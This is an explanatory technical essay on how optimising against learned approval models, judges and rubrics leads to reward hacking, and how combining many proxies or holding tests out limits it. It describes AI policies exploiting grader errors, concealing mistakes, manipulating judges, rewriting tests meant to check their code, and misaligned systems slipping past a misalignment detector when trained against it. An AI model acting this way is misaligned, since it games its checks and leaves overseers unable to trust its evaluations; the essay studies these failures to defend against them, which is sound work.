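# Using many proxy measures to limit over-optimisation of learned approval models

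## Approval models, proxies and the ways optimisation goes wrong

An approval model, which most papers call a reward model, learns to predict how much people would approve of an AI system's output, such as a summary, a piece of code or a chat reply. Developers need one because they cannot write "helpful" or "faithful to the source" as a formula, and because people cannot grade every output produced during training. Developers use the model's scores in place of human judgement and train or select a system to score highly. That system is called the policy, and one can treat it as a distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt.

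An approval model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. The score matches their aim on most ordinary outputs but not all. The harder developers optimise a policy for high scores, the more of the remaining gain comes from outputs where the two differ. Over-optimisation means continuing past the point where real quality stops improving or gets worse. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing the task better.

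### From comparisons to a score

A project on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), set out a recipe that later work has largely followed. The researchers drew several summaries of the same post from different policies and paid labellers to pick the better one of each pair. They then took a language model already fine-tuned on the task and added an output that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

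loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. If the labeller chose the output with the lower score, the loss is large, and training raises that output's score relative to the other's. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the team shifted the scale so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero.

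*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the recipe to general instructions in its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which makes labelling much faster. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The team also split the labellers into five groups and trained approval models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of their own labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of the excluded group with 69.6%. An approval model can thus predict a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller could and still be wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. Some of these errors reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Errors that follow a pattern are the more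 serious problem, because a policy can learn them.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes an output, the approval model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in both projects) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Both teams also subtracted a penalty from the score:

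R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty reduces the reward for outputs that π is much more likely to produce than π₀. This discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering and keeps its outputs close to the kind on which the approval model was reliable.

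In best-of-n, the policy generates n outputs for the same prompt, the approval model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. The method is simple and can be competitive with reinforcement learning, but it takes n times as much compute per answer. In WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, OpenAI found that best-of-64 did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

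### Measuring how hard a policy has been pushed

The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved a policy is the KL divergence between the optimised policy, π, and the original, π₀. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over outputs drawn from π, where the ratio is how many times likelier π is than π₀ to produce a given output. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that sampled from π₀ but kept only outputs from a fixed set containing a tenth of its probability would have a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats.

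For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Each possible output has a rank u by score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and one random draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws has rank u or lower only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

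| n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Every tenfold increase in n adds only a little over two nats, so best-of-n optimises weakly. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same distance.

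Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula behind these figures is an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the policy always give the good output, so its KL divergence from the original policy never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are very unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is generally true of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

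Comparing methods by KL divergence also requires caution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the score by the same amount, partly because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the score. A reinforcement-learning run at 3.62 nats is therefore not equivalent to best-of-100, even though both have the same KL divergence.

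### Goodhart's law and four ways to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version gives a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

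Regressional failure affects every imperfect proxy. If the score equals true quality plus random error, then choosing the highest scores selects for both quality and lucky errors. Suppose a few labellers clicked on the wrong answer, and the approval model learned to give a small bonus to phrases those answers contained. The highest-scoring answer out of a hundred will probably contain some of those phrases. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of the effect when quality and error both follow bell curves. An answer whose score is s points above average has an expected quality only s·V/(V + E) points above average, where V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. Expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. When the variances are equal, it rises half as fast.

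That reassurance assumes that the error follows a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make harm more likely.

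Extremal failure happens when optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs unlike any in the training comparisons. Suppose labellers saw answers of between 50 and 300 words, and the longer answer was usually better. The approval model still favours longer answers at 2,000 words, where they are no longer better, and the policy learns to write them. OpenAI's researchers saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the proxy may perform well on every typical output. Gao and colleagues expected extremal failure to account for most of the decline in quality they measured.

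In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but optimisation raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, well-informed answers tend to be both long and good, because people who know more have more to write, but making an answer longer does not make it better informed. The summarisation project measured this kind of bias directly. Labellers made small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger approval model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal category for interventions, so it fits reinforcement learning, which can teach a policy to pad, better than best-of-n, which only picks among answers the policy would have written anyway. Gao and colleagues point out that causal failure would look much like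 regressional failure in the scores.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims that reacts to the measure. For approval, that would be a policy that adapts its answers to the grader's known weaknesses, for instance by concealing an error where the grader does not check. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for this and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. By 2026 the problem had become much more prominent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating judges, complying selectively, concealing errors and rewriting the tests meant to check a policy's code among the recognised patterns.

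### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses the word "overfits" for a policy that has been optimised too far. Over-optimisation does resemble overfitting, since one measure improves while the one that matters gets worse. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. But the usual test for overfitting does not detect over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, so a developer who sets some examples aside will notice. As Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, an over-optimised policy has truly become better at getting high scores from the approval model, and it gets them on fresh prompts too. The score no longer tracks user satisfaction. This can happen even with best-of-n,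 where the policy's weights never change. The policy cannot have memorised any prompts, yet quality can fall as n grows.

Overfitting does occur in the approval model itself, which learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its errors are accidents of that sample. Lambert recounts that Anthropic tested for these errors by splitting its preference data in half, training one approval model on each half, and optimising the policy against only one of them. A gap between the two models' scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not biases common to both halves, such as a preference for long answers.

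More data reduces the accidental errors, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling for an idealised case in which the true qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the original, informed by M comparisons, can gain on average at most

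σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation cannot raise the ceiling any further, and the only way to lift it is to collect more comparisons. In their experiments a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human labellers, and they trained small approval models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They measured the best true gain that best-of-n could reach, with n up to 8,192, on 128 prompts that had played no part in training. For the smallest approval model it followed a straight line in √(log M) almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), although a line in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). Five hundred times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. And because a model supplied the labels and also defined true quality, the experiment contains none of the error that comes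 from people approving of the wrong things.

Removing the separate approval model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The paper also tests a correction for length, the best-known bias. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

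### Rubrics and judges as training signals

By 2026, a single approval model trained on human comparisons is one of several training signals. Human labelling is slow, and the training set for the summarisation project alone took thousands of hours. Language-model judges remove most of that labour, but Wang and colleagues note that the policy then learns to satisfy another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. Automatic checks such as unit tests and mathematical answer-checkers don't depend on taste, but they cover only tasks with a checkable result and don't assess how the policy reached it. Rubrics partly fill the gap between these methods. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt ("names the correct drug", "warns about the interaction"), and a judge, usually a language model, marks each as met or not met. This replaces one opaque score with many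 criteria that a person can read and dispute, and it can be used in medicine, law or essay-writing, where no program can verify the answer. The judge is still a proxy, however, and Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where policies exploit the evaluator.

### Three remedies

The standard defence is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without improving the curve. Fresh human comparisons on the current policy's outputs also help, but they require more labelling. Three other remedies change what the policy has to satisfy.

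One way to limit over-optimisation is to require good scores on many proxies at once. Developers can average several approval models into an ensemble, take the lowest score among them, or require an output to meet a long list of criteria. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model should get unremarkable scores from the others. The weakness of this approach is shared error, where several proxies make the same mistake on the same outputs. If every model overrates length, a padded answer will score too highly on all of them. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric for simplicity, but say in a footnote that the use of several "follows similar dynamics".

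Developers can also keep some measures out of both training and policy selection. The policy has not been optimised to exploit the particular errors of these held-out measures, so developers can use them to detect when the training score no longer tracks quality. Held-out measures do not protect against errors they share with the training proxies. They also stop being held out once developers use them to choose between versions of a system, because that choice is itself a form of optimisation.

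The last is to draw the criteria at random from a large pool, anew for each prompt or training step. A policy then has no short, fixed list to specialise in, and an adversarial one cannot predict which checks it will face. Over a long run, however, the draws may average out to the whole pool, and the policy would then be optimising the same target as before, with noise added.

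## Theory: what combining several proxies can and cannot remove

Developers who score each output with several proxies need a rule that turns the scores into one signal. Write r₁, …, r_k for the scores that k proxies give an output. Four rules are common:

- The average, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k, rewards a high total. An excellent score on one proxy can make up for a poor score on another.
- The minimum, or worst case, rewards improvement on whichever proxy currently gives the lowest score.
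- The average minus a variance penalty, average − λ·(variance of the k scores), rewards high scores on which the proxies agree. The weight λ sets the price of disagreement.
- A pass mark on every measure accepts an output only if each score reaches its threshold. It rewards reaching the thresholds and nothing beyond them.

The table applies the rules to three invented answers, each scored out of ten by three proxies. Only the second answer is any good.

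| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average − ½ variance | Pass mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a quirk of one proxy | 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | fails |
| Sound but unremarkable | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | passes |
| Exploits an error all three make | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | passes |

The average ranks the first answer above the second, and the other three rules correct that mistake. None of the four rules ranks the third answer below the second.

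The stricter rules also need scores on a common scale. The zero point of an approval model's scores is arbitrary, so a developer can add a constant to one model's scores without changing what they mean. Doing so doesn't change how the average ranks the answers, but it can change which proxy gives the lowest score, how far the proxies seem to disagree and which answers pass. Developers commonly fix this by subtracting each model's score for a reference answer from its other scores.

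### Averaging and the error that stays

In Gao and colleagues' bell-curve calculation, the baseline for a single proxy is half a point of expected quality for each extra point of score when quality and error both have variance 1.

Now average k such proxies, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

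[ k + k(k − 1)ρ ] / k² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Expected quality per point of averaged score is therefore 1/[1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

| Number of proxies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

With independent errors, ten proxies remove most of the problem. At ρ = 0.5, ten proxies give 0.65, and adding more can't raise this above 0.67. However many proxies are combined, if their errors have correlation ρ, they do no better than 1/ρ independent ones, which is two at ρ = 0.5 and five at ρ = 0.2. The correlation therefore matters more than the number of proxies. A later section covers measurements of this correlation for real judges.

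The gain is even smaller for a fixed amount of search, because averaging narrows the spread of scores, so each additional point takes more search. Best-of-100 picks an answer about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score. In this model, the expected quality of that answer is 1.77 standard deviations above average with one proxy, 2.39 with ten independent proxies and 2.01 with ten at ρ = 0.5, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge.

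The ceiling exists because the proxies share some of their error. Each proxy's error can be split into a shared part S, with variance ρ, and an individual part, with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging shrinks the individual parts towards zero but leaves S unchanged. The other rules do not remove S either. If an answer gains two points from S, all k scores rise by two, so the average and the minimum also rise by two and the answer is two points closer to every pass mark. The variance between proxies does not change, so disagreement between them can reveal only the errors they do not share.

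A policy cannot exploit an error that proxies share if it shifts every answer's score by the same amount. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to true reward plus a constant ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n still selects the best sample. The relevant ρ is the correlation between the proxies' errors that vary across answers to the same prompt.

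### Pass marks and blind spots

Suppose a test passes 10% of bad candidates. If three such tests have independent errors, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad candidates pass all three. Now suppose that 5% of bad candidates have a flaw that none of the tests can detect. Each test still passes 10% of bad candidates on its own, so the shared flaw cannot be seen in its pass rate. But at least 5% of bad candidates now pass all three tests, at least fifty times as many as before. Adding more tests with the same blind spot cannot reduce this share below 5%.

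The effect on the accepted candidates depends on how rare good candidates are. If 1% of candidates are good and the tests pass every good one, 91% of the accepted candidates are good when the tests err independently, but only about 17% are good with the 5% blind spot.

Searching through more candidates makes an exploit more likely to get through. Wahi notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the starting policy and on the number of draws. Among 60 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes every test is about 6% with independent tests and 95% with the blind spot. Independent tests also reach 95% after about 3,000 draws, so they don't prevent the exploit, but finding it takes fifty times as many draws. Reinforcement learning increases the risk further because it makes whatever passed more likely on the next attempt.

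Setting thresholds on additional measures catches errors that affect only one measure. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Requiring improvement on both measures would have ruled out the revision.

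Requiring candidates to pass every test also rejects some good ones. If each test wrongly fails 10% of good candidates, independently of the others, 73% of good candidates pass three tests and only 35% pass ten. Developers can lower the thresholds to accept more good candidates, but this also admits more bad ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

The averaging calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) examines what happens when they are not. An error X has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

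Their central proof is about the KL penalty. If heavy-tailed errors give the proxy's scores a heavy tail, then for any target score, however high, some policy reaches it on average with a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as one likes. The policy concentrates on a few absurdly overrated outputs. Take all outputs with an error above some level t and raise their combined probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average score whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

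(10/t)·log[ (10/t) / P(X > t) ]

and it depends on how rare the outputs were to begin with.

| P(X > x) | Level t | New probability of outputs above t | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ (heavy) | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| e^(−x) (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−x) (light) | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a 10-point gain in score requires about 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, whatever t the policy uses. With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence by writing one overrated answer in every 10,000. A larger penalty β does not prevent this, since the policy can always move to a higher t. If true quality has a light tail, it cannot have improved much in a policy this close to its starting point, even though the score has risen. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

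The problem can also arise without KL divergence. The paper also considers accepting any output whose score exceeds a threshold, with errors independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of accepted outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted outputs instead grows indefinitely.

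The effect of heavy-tailed errors depends strongly on how the proxies are combined. An average of ten proxies inherits the heavy tail, because one enormous error still dominates after division by ten. If each proxy errs independently with tail 1/x³, the tail of the average is about 1/(100x³) for large x. This is a hundred times thinner but has the same shape, so the proof still applies. The minimum is large only if all ten errors are large together, so its tail is 1/x³⁰. This is still heavy by the formal definition, but an error above 10 now has probability 10⁻³⁰ instead of 10⁻³, and no realistic search would find one. If even one proxy has a light upper tail, so does the minimum. With pass marks, a huge score counts no more than an adequate one. If all the proxies share a heavy-tailed error, the minimum is as vulnerable as the average, but under pass marks a larger error adds nothing once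 the marks are met.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The proof shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. They also tested two open approval models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were close to a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences that this model badly overrates. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would use more than 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points. Heavy tails therefore seem a poor explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

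Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality depend on each other, and they give an example with no heavy tails. Quality follows a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy equals true quality for answers more than one standard deviation above or below average. For answers in between, its error follows a bell curve with variance 4. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, and the expected quality of the top scorers levels off at no more than one standard deviation above average.

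Averaging can fix the problem in this example. With k independent proxies of this kind, the error variance for middling answers is 4/k. With at least five proxies, the variance falls below 1 and the very highest scores go to excellent answers again. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25 or more, the variance never falls below 1, however many proxies the developer adds.

### What no proxy measures

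So far, every proxy has been a noisy measure of overall quality, but a proxy can also leave out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L valuable attributes and a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value.

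The basic result is that if optimisation converges, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an unmeasured attribute were still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute and get a higher score, so optimisation would not have converged.

Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, and the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, utility starts at 18. Maximising a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement raises both to 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 6 to 14.1, while utility falls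 from 18 to 14.1. The maximum possible utility is 20, with all four attributes at 5.

More proxies help here only if they cover more attributes. Ten different measures of revenue and engagement still lead to an end point of 14.1 if their combined weight on the two is equal. Adding a measure of diversity raises the end point to 17.3, still below the start. Taking the minimum does not help either, because the optimiser can use resources from well-being to raise all the measured attributes together. With pass marks, by contrast, the optimiser can reach the maximum score without using the whole budget. Pass marks of 5 for revenue and engagement use up half of it, and after that, taking more from the other two attributes does not raise the score, but neither does protecting them.

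Driving an attribute to its floor is not always disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition that guarantees disaster. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that have at least a given utility must be compact for every level of utility. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that the condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an unmeasured attribute is low enough.

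In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on low floors. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. Optimising the proxy ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at its floor of zero. This lowers utility if the world starts with 3 of each but raises it slightly if the world starts with 2 of each, and the condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Utility can be compressed to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The proxy then fails in the same way, but the condition no longer holds.

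Neth offers two replacements. "Minimal Balance" requires that in every best possible state, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. If so, maximising the proxy cannot produce the best state. "Actual Balance" requires that some unmeasured feature is above its floor today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If so, proxy optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance seems more useful because a developer can ask directly whether there is something unmeasured whose complete loss no gain in the scores could make up for. Both results concern only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the decline begins.

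Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show, under further assumptions, that changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds can lead to the best state. At each step the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resource, while all the others stay fixed. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that they use proxies because they cannot do so. He raises the same difficulty for requiring good results on a whole set of proxies, because the set can still miss a feature that nobody knows how to measure.

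### Adding scores as a logical AND

Where developers can name and measure the properties they want, they still have to stop a surplus of one from paying for a shortage of another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule for this from probability. They call an answer good in some respect if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the standard model of comparisons, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the reference answer's. They replace each raw score with the logarithm of this probability and add up the results:

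u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(r_k − r_k,ref)

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer, u is the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect.

In the paper's worked example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties. A second answer has a 45% chance on the first property and a 99% chance on the other. The two answers' raw scores have the same sum, so training on the sum would favour neither. The first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, while the second has about a 45% chance. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on u favours the first answer by a factor of about 1.8.

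The transformation also changes what a single proxy rewards. Well below the reference, u rises in step with the raw score, but above it, the curve flattens towards zero. When an answer's chance of beating the reference goes from 99% to 99.9%, training on raw scores makes it ten times as likely relative to the alternative, while training on u makes it only 1.01 times as likely. Since u can never exceed zero, an enormous score on one proxy adds almost nothing beyond a moderately high one, which prevents the heavy-tail exploit.

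Wang and colleagues tested the rule with separate approval models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. They used a larger model, which took no part in the optimisation, to judge whether answers beat the starting policy's median on both properties. They compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of raw scores, using the best-performing of nine weights. The transformed sum did better both in best-of-n, with n up to 191, and in reinforcement learning. It did better even when the policy had barely changed and there was little reward hacking to prevent, which suggests that the AND effect accounts for part of the gain. In single-property runs, the transformed score also led to fewer needless lists and fewer reflexive suggestions to see a doctor or lawyer, both of which the raw scores encouraged.

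A major limitation of these results is that the judge learned from the same preference data as the approval models, so it could not detect any bias in that data. The choice of reference also matters a good deal, since the transformation did worse than the raw scores when it used a single fixed reference value for every prompt.

The independence assumption is reasonable for two different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but it fails for several approval models of the same property that make the same mistakes. If a developer adds up ten identical copies of one proxy, the sum is ten times the original u. Keeping the weight of the KL penalty the same then optimises that proxy ten times as hard. Averaging the transformed scores would avoid this but not remove the error that the copies share.

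### Training against the worst plausible reward

The minimum protects only against the proxies a developer has. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends the idea to proxies that nobody has built. It starts from one known proxy and a reference policy, and assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy over the situations that arise under the reference policy. Infinitely many reward functions satisfy this assumption, and the method trains a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them is worst for it, hence the name "max-min".

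This sounds intractable, but the worst case has a formula. Measure all rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Every candidate for the true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown component that has no correlation with the proxy. The worst candidate is the one whose unknown component is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. The new policy's true gain over the reference policy is therefore at least

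r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(D − P²)

where P is its average proxy score and D is the χ² divergence, a measure of distance that punishes large increases in probability much more severely than KL divergence does. The second term charges the policy for any movement that the proxy score does not account for.

The bound is very cautious. If scores follow a bell curve and a policy keeps only the top tenth of the reference policy's outputs, its average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the reference. The formula then guarantees a true gain of 0.52 at r = 0.9, but allows a loss of 1.53 at r = 0.4. Keeping only the top hundredth raises the average score to 2.67, but the formula now allows a loss of 1.78 even at r = 0.9. If the errors were bell-curve noise, the same policy would gain 2.4 at that r. The bound is so much lower because it also covers the case where the true reward penalises exactly what the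 policy has learned to do.

The guarantee requires that the true reward have the stated correlation with the proxy and that the policy stay within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits. Outside those situations, the correlation gives no information about the true reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. They mainly compared it with an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy without calculating the worst-case reward exactly. The max-min policies had better worst-case returns, but this is weak evidence because the method optimises worst-case return. Their true rewards are stronger evidence, and these were competitive but not clearly better. In the language-model setting, an ensemble of approval models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

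Choosing r is the main practical difficulty, because nobody knows the true correlation. The team tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a blood-glucose control simulation. A variant of the method restricts the worst case to weighted sums of known features, which makes it less pessimistic and easier to interpret. This variant lost its advantage when the test reward included features missing from training, such as the political cost of pandemic measures, so the omitted-attribute problem returns if the set of possible rewards is too narrow.

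### Which failures combination addresses

Combining proxies helps most with regressional failure, where selection favours candidates whose proxy scores are too high by chance. Averaging reduces the error specific to each proxy at a known rate, and if the proxies have independent errors, it can remove nearly all of the error.

Extremal failure occurs when the policy produces outputs unlike any in the training comparisons. How much combining proxies helps depends on how they extrapolate to such outputs. If their scores diverge, taking the minimum or penalising variance steers the policy back towards familiar outputs. But approval models trained on the same comparisons may extrapolate the same way, and then their agreement on a 2,000-word answer is weak evidence that the answer is good. Experiments with simulated judges, covered later, test how often this happens.

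Reducing causal failure requires a proxy that the same shortcut cannot raise. For example, padding an explanation can raise the scores of any number of approval models, but it does not make the code more likely to pass a unit test. Adding one measure that the shortcut cannot affect helps more than adding ten that it can, provided the rule for combining scores does not let those ten outweigh it. This is a reason to use the minimum score or a pass mark instead of the average.

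Combining proxies is least reliable against adversarial failure. With more judges, a deceptive answer has to get past all of them, which is harder than getting past one. But the figures of 0.1% and 5% apply to candidates that come up by chance. A policy with information about the judges' weaknesses can use it to target answers that pass every test, so the rarity of such answers offers much less protection.

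## Theory: why a measure kept out of training tells more

Developers can hold a test back, run it when training is over and discard any system that fails. This also favours systems that pass, so it is tempting to see it as a gentler form of training on the test. In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that it is nothing of the kind, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. A 2026 essay, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, drew on his argument in a wider debate about which measures developers should train on. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.)

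### One test, used as a filter or as a target

In MacDermott's example, developers want an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what they intend and doesn't just appear to. They have a list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned system. They also have a test, which 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass. The test is easy to circumvent, because a tiny change to the weights of a misaligned system that fails can make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

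Suppose the developers pick ideas at random, test each finished system and discard the failures. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the systems that pass are therefore aligned. This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

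The odds before the test are 1 to 9. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

MacDermott thinks that if the developers penalised failure on the test during training, about 10% of the resulting systems would be aligned, the same share as with no test, because training would make the tiny change that lets a misaligned system pass when it would otherwise have failed. Unlike the 50%, which follows arithmetically from the assumptions, the 10% is a judgement about how training behaves, and MacDermott acknowledges that nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path training takes.

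He compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. If you ask strangers in the street, most of the correct answers will come from people who speak French, but if you put up a poster with the sentence and a cash prize, anyone with a phone can look up the answer.

The filter becomes much stronger with several tests if their errors are independent. Three independent tests of the same quality each multiply the odds by 9, raising them from 1:9 to 81:1. If the three always agree, the second and third add nothing. The table also includes the previous section's blind spot, a flaw that 5% of misaligned systems have and no test detects.

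| Held-out tests | Share of passing systems that are aligned | Average number of runs to get a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 5.6 |
| Three that always agree | 50% | 5.6 |
| Three, independent | 98.8% | 13.6 |
| Three, with the blind spot | 62% | 8.5 |
| Ten, with the blind spot | 44% | 12.5 |

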